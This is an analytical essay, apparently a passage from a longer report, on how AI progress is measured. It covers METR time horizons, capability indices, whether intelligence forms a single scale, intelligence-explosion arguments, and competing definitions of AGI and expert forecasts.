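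Many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, just as developers began training models to reason. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply if he removes a statistical adjustment that shrinks the slopes. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions from software work, while most of the rest take many steps. The trend steepens at about the point where models moved from the first group to the second.

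Epoch AI had checked the ECI against other measures, and Lewis's account loosely fits the results. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, separates models less sharply and, as a single benchmark, doesn't combine old and new tests. In the combined mathematics index, only one component, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024. It separates models 30 to 40% less sharply than the later ones, and Lewis sees a smaller acceleration in that index than in the ECI. But the WeirdML result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not aimed their training at such tasks.

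Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The ECI formula gives each benchmark its own slope to allow for sharper tests. If the benchmarks' curves all share a shape, the formula corrects for the increase in sharpness and the acceleration is real. Older benchmarks may also seem less sharp only because most of the models in the data score near the top of them. Recalculating the index from older or newer benchmarks alone would be an obvious test, but Lewis did not run it because he expected that the smaller dataset would not show an acceleration even if one had happened.

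The ECI's bend comes five months before the first reasoning models, which counts against the view that they caused all of it, but the data may be too noisy to date the bend that precisely. Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models released in the same months would help test one part of Lewis's account, since a sharper test should widen the gaps within both groups. It would not rule out the other part, because tests that happen to favour reasoning would make reasoning models appear to improve faster. For now, it is safest to describe the 90% speed-up only as a change in how fast ECI scores rise.

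### Is every doubling the same step?

Counting doublings avoids the strange result for Opus 4.6, but it assumes that every doubling is an equal step. If tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two, as Nguyen and Fithian found, the nearly four doublings in that range reflect only a small gain in capability. Their model lets difficulty follow a flexible curve, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line.

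A flexible curve can fit noise, so the researchers repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Their two statistical models both did better than a slightly improved version of METR's fit on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same curves.

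Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match. This is the best argument for treating METR's logarithmic axis as an interval scale, because in their model an extra unit of ability adds the same amount to a system's log-odds of success on every task.

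That is partly an assumption of the model, which gives all systems and tasks the same slope. It also applies only to the odds of passing METR's tasks. Lewis objects that such scales accurately measure the wrong thing, since nobody knows how the odds of answering test questions translate into capability more generally.

The size of a doubling also seems to have changed between versions of METR's tasks, even though METR kept most of the original tasks. Costa compared seven systems that METR measured on both versions and found that one doubling on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The estimate is rough, because Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31 systems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) also points out that the two versions share 155 tasks, so they are not independent measurements.

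There are few independent checks. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate. METR's programme supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative measurements, so a bias in its tasks would affect most of the evidence.

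One informal comparison suggests that the growth rates of time horizons vary less between sets of tasks than the horizons themselves. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-4 at 24 minutes, about seven times METR's. But its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's 4.3. Language models guessed how long the tasks would take humans, so the analysis is weak evidence about the actual times.

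### Forecasts that do not need equal intervals

A reply to Lewis's post states that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. They still have good reasons to use them. Stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it, so the ranking holds whatever the true intervals are. But two measures can rank the same models differently. METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gave Opus 4.5 a record 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

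Human time also has a practical meaning that index points lack. A manager knows roughly what two days of a professional's work costs, and can use that to judge whether an agent that succeeds half the time on two-day problems is worth trying. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and that horizons in other fields may differ by orders of magnitude, so the manager would need a horizon measured on tasks like their own. An interval scale of intelligence would not remove the need to choose suitable tasks.

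Changing the scale also doesn't affect forecasts of when a measure will reach a threshold. If the horizon reaches 40 hours in a certain month, its logarithm reaches the logarithm of 40 hours in the same month. A forecaster needs a scale on which past progress has been regular, but that scale doesn't have to measure intelligence.

The choice of scale still affects the forecast. Suppose someone treats the two Opus models as three months apart and extends the line through them to a working year of 2,000 hours. The line gets there 17 months after Opus 4.6 if progress is measured in doublings, but 70 years after if it is measured in minutes. Two points aren't enough to tell which scale is right, but a longer record can help. METR compared the fits for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in minutes.

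Forecasters can also compare how long two developers took to move between the same two scores. If one took a year to get from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's and another took six months, the second was faster, however much the scale distorts the size of that gap.

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because money means something without any theory of capability. But measuring a trend in money does not make it safe to extend. Another reader observes that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

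The table sorts common claims by what they require of a scale.

| Claim | What it requires | Do current measures support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is better at programming than model A | Order | Yes, if B leads on several suitable tests |
| One developer is six months behind another | The dates when each reached the same score | Yes, for the abilities tested |
| A model will pass half of a named set of 40-hour tasks by 2027 | A regular past trend | Yes, as a forecast that people can check |
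| Time horizons are growing exponentially | A ratio scale of human time | Yes, for METR's kinds of task |
| AI capability grew 90% faster after April 2024 | Equal intervals of capability | Only for ECI points |
| AI is twice as smart as it was last year | A ratio scale of intelligence | No |

A forecast of a year-long time horizon is harder to classify. It doesn't need a scale of intelligence, because it concerns tasks of a stated length, but it extends the relationship between human time and difficulty far beyond METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the same relationship will hold for longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rises between a week and a month, models could pass through that range very quickly, as they did between two and 30 minutes. If it rises steeply, models would reach the year-long horizon later than forecast, even if they kept improving at the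 same rate.

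## Is intelligence one quantity that can rise past the human range?

To speak of AI rising "past" human intelligence is to assume a single quantity that people and machines both have, so that one can rank above the other. The steps on that scale can be uneven, as long as it puts them in order. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any such quantity exists. They point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence already assumes one, because every system needs a place on the vertical axis.

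### The general factor

The best evidence for a single quantity comes from people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called the general factor, or g. In the simplest model,

score on a test = λ × g + s

Here s is the part of a score specific to that test, including luck, and λ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly scores depend on g. If scores and g are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.85 would have a correlation of about 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gives that correlation for the verbal and mathematics halves of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

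The factor describes the correlations without explaining them. Alexander suggests many causes for them, including schooling, health, nutrition and brain biology. He also mentions that Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. That score, which is in the top 1%, could seem surprisingly low for the world's best chess player or surprisingly high for someone who stood out only for chess.

AI models show a similar pattern. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines each model's results on dozens of benchmarks into one number. The discussion around the LessWrong post *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* includes a suggestion that the amount of computation acts as the g of AI systems, since adding more has improved so many abilities at once.

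### A measure for any agent

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence for any agent, human or not. According to Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, they drew on 70 existing definitions and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They called their measure universal intelligence:

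Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing an action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward is at most 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment μ. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent needs to do well in many of them to get a high score.

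Nobody can compute this score, because no general method can find K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those may run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that do.

The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Suppose, with invented figures, that agent A earns 0.9 in a game and 0.1 in a maze, while agent B does the reverse. If the game takes 10 bits to describe and the maze takes 13, the game counts eight times as much, and A scores about four times as high as B on these two environments. In a language where the lengths are swapped, B scores about four times as high as A. An agent that did better in every environment would score higher in any language.

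### Intelligence as a bundle of abilities

Alexander defends the everyday concept of intelligence, which needs no exact formula, by comparing it to strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he could lift more, grip harder and beat her in a fight. These abilities correlate closely enough for one word to cover them. People's left-hand and right-hand grip strengths correlate at 0.76, about the same as their scores on the two halves of the SAT. But the question of whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because Schwarzenegger might lift more but box worse.

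In the same way, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but there is no objective answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven. Alexander extends the concept to animals, arguing that a species' general abilities depend largely on its number of neurons and how long it has to learn. He acknowledges exceptions, such as birds that navigate by instinct, and says people are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way.

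His other argument comes from the history of AI. Researchers spent decades trying to program an understanding of language or vision by hand, and then OpenAI did better by giving a large general-purpose network more computation and data. This pattern, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, is good evidence that the same inputs can raise many abilities together. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* replies that AI models perform several distinct functions, so a useful account of their intelligence has to separate those functions.

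### How wide is the human range?

If people and machines share a rough scale, the width of the human range affects how long AI will spend at human level. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 blog post by Alexander, starts with Yudkowsky's argument that people overestimate the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. By most objective measures, such as brain structure or how much evolution was needed, Yudkowsky thinks this gap is tiny next to the one between a mouse and a chimpanzee. On this view, AI might take ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, another ten to reach an ordinary person, and one more day to reach Einstein.

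The researcher Katja Grace found that chess programs took about 50 years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually for a long time, but their final advance was quick. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

Alexander considers several ways to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with this record:

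- **Chess may not suit the brain.** He imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. If the brain plays chess in a similarly roundabout way, weak players may be close to as bad as possible. But driving should suit the brain much better, and self-driving cars also seemed stuck for years between the worst and best human drivers.
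- **Human-level results may be averages.** A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes and cope badly with ice, and so come out as an ordinary driver overall. Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average lands in the human range so often.
- **The human range may really be wide.** On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the least able person might score 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the climb would then take place among people.

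For the last of these, he uses brain size as a very rough check. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. The smallest brain was 550 cubic centimetres larger than a large chimpanzee's. But size is a weak guide to ability. Alexander puts its correlation with intelligence in people at about 0.2, and Sotala cites an average of 0.4 from brain imaging.

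The answer also depends on whether steps are compared by ratio or by difference, which is again the problem of unequal intervals. A measure that adjusts brain size for body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger by difference (5 against 2).

The time AI takes to cross the human range on a task is easier to measure, and it varies a lot. Chess took about half a century, while general-purpose models nearly caught up with human experts on MMLU in four years. So a wide human range would not guarantee a slow crossing. Alexander adds that if evolution produced such a large gain in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

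### Objections to a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, he argues, scientists should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas, but they have no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things.

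Kelly expects the same of AI, because engineers cannot optimise everything at once and a general-purpose machine will lose to specialised ones. This is a good argument when the machines are built with the same resources, but a larger general system may beat a smaller specialised one. It can also use specialised tools, as a person uses a calculator.

He also found no evidence in 2017 that AI's intelligence was growing exponentially, though the resources going into it were. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. METR's time horizons have since shown an exponential trend in results, but they measure the length of tasks AI can complete.

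The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. The same basketball move may be smart or stupid depending on whether the team wants to win or lose, and whether it is playing under professional or college rules. On this view, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no single algorithm could be good at everything.

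Pinker debated this in 2022 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the exchange on his blog. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson recalls that in a wider discussion, Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Aaronson's side by its abilities. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he gave the example of a machine that thinks exactly as Einstein did, only a thousand times faster, which almost anyone would call superintelligent.

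Pinker answered that being able to imagine Superman and list his powers doesn't mean that some advanced physiology could supply them all. His reply casts doubt on whether anyone knows how to build such a machine, but it doesn't make Aaronson's example incoherent. The example avoids the problem of many dimensions because the machine has all of Einstein's mental abilities plus speed. Real AI models are harder to compare with Einstein because their strengths are very different from his.

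In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain works together with a body, an environment and a culture, and a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Much of what people can do also comes from books, tools and other people, so improving a single brain would achieve less than it seems. This argument has less force for AI models that can already use those books and tools.

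In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguished skill from the efficiency with which a system acquires it. For a given range of tasks, his measure is roughly

intelligence ≈ skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two chess programs start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain rating after a thousand games while the other takes ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The definition still allows comparisons, but only for a stated range of tasks. It could also rank two systems in the opposite order from a benchmark, because a benchmark measures only the skill they end up with.

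### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who criticised the usual picture in which AI progresses from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence. In her view, chatbots fit none of these stages. They are much more general than a chess program and already surpass people in some ways, but they have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. She calls them savant systems. She warns that AI may never go through a stage of behaving like a normal human, so people who expect that stage before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

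Someone who believes in a single scale could accept all this and say that a system might still reach the human level overall with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses, just as two hikers can reach the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

To show why, they imagine someone who lists every kind of mental task, gives each a weight and combines a system's results into one number, perhaps with a heavy penalty for failing at something important. The result might be 3.56, but an equally reasonable list with other weights would give a very different number, and they see no principled way to choose between them. For example, recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is not clear that vision belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles.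 Yet leaving it out would exclude a huge part of what human minds do.

A single ability underlying performance on all these tasks would help to settle the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that people have such an ability, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are disposed to perform several more specific mental operations. This is their least convincing step, because the correlations behind g are strong. Their claim that an IQ test can track broad ability in people without doing so in machines is more convincing. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but hardly anyone concludes that they can do everything an above-average person can.

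Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but it has no weights for combining the results into one number. By this standard people are limited too. They would quickly fail in the deep sea or the Earth's crust, and they cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

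The two philosophers propose the terms "familiar" and "strange" instead of "narrow" and "general". An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is stranger than either, since even an octopus has a body and looks for food and mates.

Their main example of strangeness is the adversarial image, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier mislabel it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers making these mistakes were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, though critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the classifiers never learned the concepts. People also make strange mistakes, but they don't treat optical illusions as proof that humans lack general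 intelligence.

Neither a ridiculous error nor an excellent test result therefore shows how capable a system is overall. The paper also predicts that AI with a mixture of superhuman strengths and subhuman gaps is much more likely than AI that outperforms people at virtually everything, because people will keep some advantages as long as their minds work differently. This prediction is more doubtful, since different designs make gaps likely but do not show which gaps will last.

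### Do people and AI models share an axis?

Correlations depend on who or what is in the sample. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, even though they don't measure a common ability. A model's release date may play the same role as age. Newer models have usually had more computation and better training, so they tend to score higher on everything. So one number can summarise the differences among models well without measuring the same thing as g in people.

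The table gives an invented example with two abilities, everyday mathematics and everyday vision.

| | Mathematics | Vision | Total, equal weights | Total, vision counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60 | 75 | 135 | 210 |
| Early model | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Middle model | 60 | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Latest model | 90 | 45 | 135 | 180 |

Mathematical and visual ability are perfectly correlated across the three models. If only mathematics counts, the middle model has already reached human level. If the two abilities count equally, the latest model has just reached it. If vision counts twice as much as mathematics, no model has. We can't tell from the correlation which answer is right.

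Better evidence would come from giving people and models the same wide range of tasks. If one scale measured the intelligence of both, a person and a model with equal overall scores should do poorly on roughly the same tasks. Alexander's comparison of species helps a little because it covers more than one kind of brain, but all of those brains evolved and are made of neurons.

### Can a jagged system be superhuman?

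Jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI system's abilities compared with a person's, makes overall comparisons difficult, but some are possible without a single scale. A system that is better than every person at every ability on a list ranks above them all, however one weights the abilities. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it ranks some pairs but not others. It places Einstein above a toddler but does not rank Einstein against Beethoven. Kelly's claim that nobody can rank a squirrel against an octopus, even if true, does not rule out something smarter than people.

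A gap in a system's abilities today may not be permanent. Moravec compares human abilities to an uneven landscape and AI progress to a rising flood, which reaches the low ground first but can eventually cover all of it. In chess, for example, people could still exploit weaknesses in programs long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, even though the programs were stronger overall.

METR has found that time horizons rise at similar rates in several fields but from different levels. Suppose the horizon in one field is 100 times longer than in another, and both double every 4.3 months. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so the weaker field would reach any given horizon about 29 months after the stronger one. The gap would still be hundredfold after those 29 months, but even the system's weaker ability could by then be above the human level.

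The calculation fails if the weaker ability improves more slowly or stops improving. That could easily happen, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. People could also keep an advantage at some obscure tasks indefinitely, since there are endless possible tasks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for exceptions like these, because it requires a system to greatly exceed people only in "virtually all domains of interest". Which domains are of interest depends on the forecast. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could run a laboratory needs a different list from one who wants to know when it could run a company. The system also need not be a single model. Several machines that cover one another's weaknesses might do everything better than people, even if Kelly is right that no one machine will.

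### Self-improvement without a single scale

The philosopher David Chalmers has given one of the most careful versions of the argument that AI could go far beyond human intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

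1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only if no disaster, decision not to build the system, or other obstacle prevents it. The argument for the third premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same.

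These definitions assume a single measure of intelligence, and the definition of AI++ also compares distances on it. Chalmers admits that someone might deny that such a measure exists, and later restates the argument without it. The new version requires an ability, G, such that a system with more of it can build a system with still more. It also requires that another ability people care about, H, rises along with G. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, G and H can grow far beyond the human level, whether or not either counts as intelligence.

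For example, G might be skill at AI research and H skill at biology. If each generation of systems had 10% more G than the last, G would be almost 11 times its starting level after 25 generations. H would have to keep rising too, though not necessarily at the same rate.

Alexander makes the same point by imagining a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. A "strength explosion" therefore makes sense, even though strength is only a loose bundle of abilities.

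Chalmers's second version answers the objection that an intelligence explosion is meaningless without a single scale, but it doesn't show that an explosion will happen. An explosion would require G to keep improving, which Thorstad disputes. In his working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on implausible assumptions about growth.

H must also rise with G, though jaggedness is a reason to doubt that it always will. A system could become much better at AI research by writing better code without getting better at negotiating. But a system that is good enough at AI research might also design better training in negotiation, so an increase in G could raise H even if the two abilities have little in common.

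### How far above the best people?

Kelly asks why human intelligence should not already be at or near the maximum. Sotala answers that biology limits human intelligence for reasons unrelated to how useful more of it would be. The birth canal restricts head size, the brain uses a lot of energy, and neurons send signals slowly. It would be a coincidence if these limits stopped human intelligence exactly at the point where more of it would no longer help.

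Sotala also finds that extra ability still helps at the top of the human range. A long-running American study has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Of those in the bottom quarter of the top 1%, 20% earned a doctorate and 3.8% earned a patent. In the top quarter, the figures were 32% and 7.5%, and among a group selected at one in 10,000, 19% earned a patent. Some of the difference may come from the opportunities that high scores bring, but there is no sign of a plateau.

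To estimate what greater ability could achieve, Sotala divides expertise into recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen next. Research on decision-making suggests that people's simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. Computer models can already handle thousands of variables, but combining many different kinds of knowledge in one simulation is much harder.

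A forecasting tournament gives some idea of how much better prediction can get. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. By the end of the second year, they had an error score of 0.07 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Even a perfect forecaster could lower that score by only 0.07, so a superhuman one would have to show its advantage on harder questions or over longer periods.

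The world also limits prediction. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow over time, and forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. People become true experts mainly in fields with stable patterns and quick feedback. Research that Sotala cites finds that chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters perform well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform poorly.

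Some of these limits may change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories, and AI might find patterns in human behaviour that people have missed. But more intelligence helps less where little can be predicted. An AI system could be far better at mathematics than the best mathematician, but only slightly better at picking individual shares than the best stockbroker.

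## What counts as human-level or superhuman AI?

AI systems can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so anyone forecasting human-level AI needs a rule for deciding when it has arrived. The rule has to specify which tasks count, whether they include physical work, which people the system must match, how reliably it must perform, and how much it may cost. Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that dates from 1997. People who use the term still don't agree on a rule.

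### Which tasks and which people?

In 1965 I. J. Good set one of the strictest thresholds. His "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. A machine that outdid every scientist but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would not qualify. But his argument for runaway improvement depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" systems do at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" systems reach the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" systems reach the 99th, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everybody.

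A system can reach a given level of performance on one narrow task or on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow.

This scheme compares AI systems only with adults who already have the skill in question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, instead proposes a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and a model programs as well as the median programmer. The model is at the 50th percentile of programmers but at about the 95th percentile of adults, because it outperforms the 90% who can't program and half of those who can.

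Burnell and colleagues divide thinking into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give people and AI systems the same unpublished tests under the same conditions, then find each system's percentile among people on each faculty. In their view, a system above the human median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. But almost certainly, well under half of people would meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it, though the true share is higher because mental abilities correlate in people.

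### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and divides those into narrower ones.

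Ten broad abilities count for 10 percentage points each, so a system that passes everything scores 100%. The tasks resemble those in tests for people, such as retelling a story, finding the way through a maze or repeating a rhythm. Graders can assess a system by hand, so two graders may give it different totals.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
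| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that rate it would reach 100% around the start of 2029, but there are good reasons to doubt that date. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and the score for storing new memories stayed at zero, so it has no upward trend to extend.

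*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average can hide the complete absence of one ability behind exceptional strength in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

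Developers already work around a model's poor memory by giving it an entire codebase to read at the start of a task, or by letting it search for facts it can't recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they concede that counting the tools is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

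The choice of testing software can decide whether a system passes a benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Jobs, costs and profits

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This ties the threshold to work people pay for, but leaves open which work is valuable. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that the answer depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The definition also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect it doesn't,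 because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Few definitions mention what the AI costs to run, but one used in a series of expert surveys by the research group AI Impacts does. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when machines would reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning they could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An AI lawyer as good as any human one but ten times as expensive would not meet this definition.

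The AI Futures Project uses two thresholds in the forecasts it published in November 2026. The first, from Lifland and colleagues, is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. It needs no other abilities, so this threshold is close to what Good's argument requires. The threshold compares whole workforces, so thousands of fast copies could make up for somewhat weaker judgement in each one. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is much broader because it requires an AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

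| Threshold | Tasks | People to match | Reliability and cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Every intellectual activity | Anyone, however clever | Not stated | No |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not stated | Unclear |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most non-physical tasks | The median adult with the relevant skill | Not stated | No |
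| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | Accuracy and speed count, cost does not | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Human workers | Better and cheaper | Yes, as worded |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | AI research | The world's best researchers | Good enough for a company to prefer it | No |
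| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Virtually all tasks, including all white-collar work | Top experts | Not stated | Unclear |

None of these definitions gives a required success rate, though the choice of rate can matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but little more than an hour at 80%, so whether it can do a day's work depends on how often it is allowed to fail.

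*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments watch for particular abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, instead of waiting for AGI. A system could threaten national security even if it couldn't fold clothes. This is sensible policy advice, and it also gives forecasters narrower questions that are easier to check.

### How wording moves the date

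The forecasts of 2047 for machines better than people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour come from a survey by Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

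One group of 1,714 people estimated when machines could perform every task, and a separate group of 774 did the same for every occupation. In both cases, machines had to be better and cheaper than people, and respondents were to judge what would be feasible, regardless of adoption. The groups' dates for a 10% probability were ten years apart (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations), but their dates for a 50% probability were 69 years apart.

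Earlier surveys also showed this gap. The first in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put full automation 122 years away, about 77 years after machines would surpass people at every task. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years.

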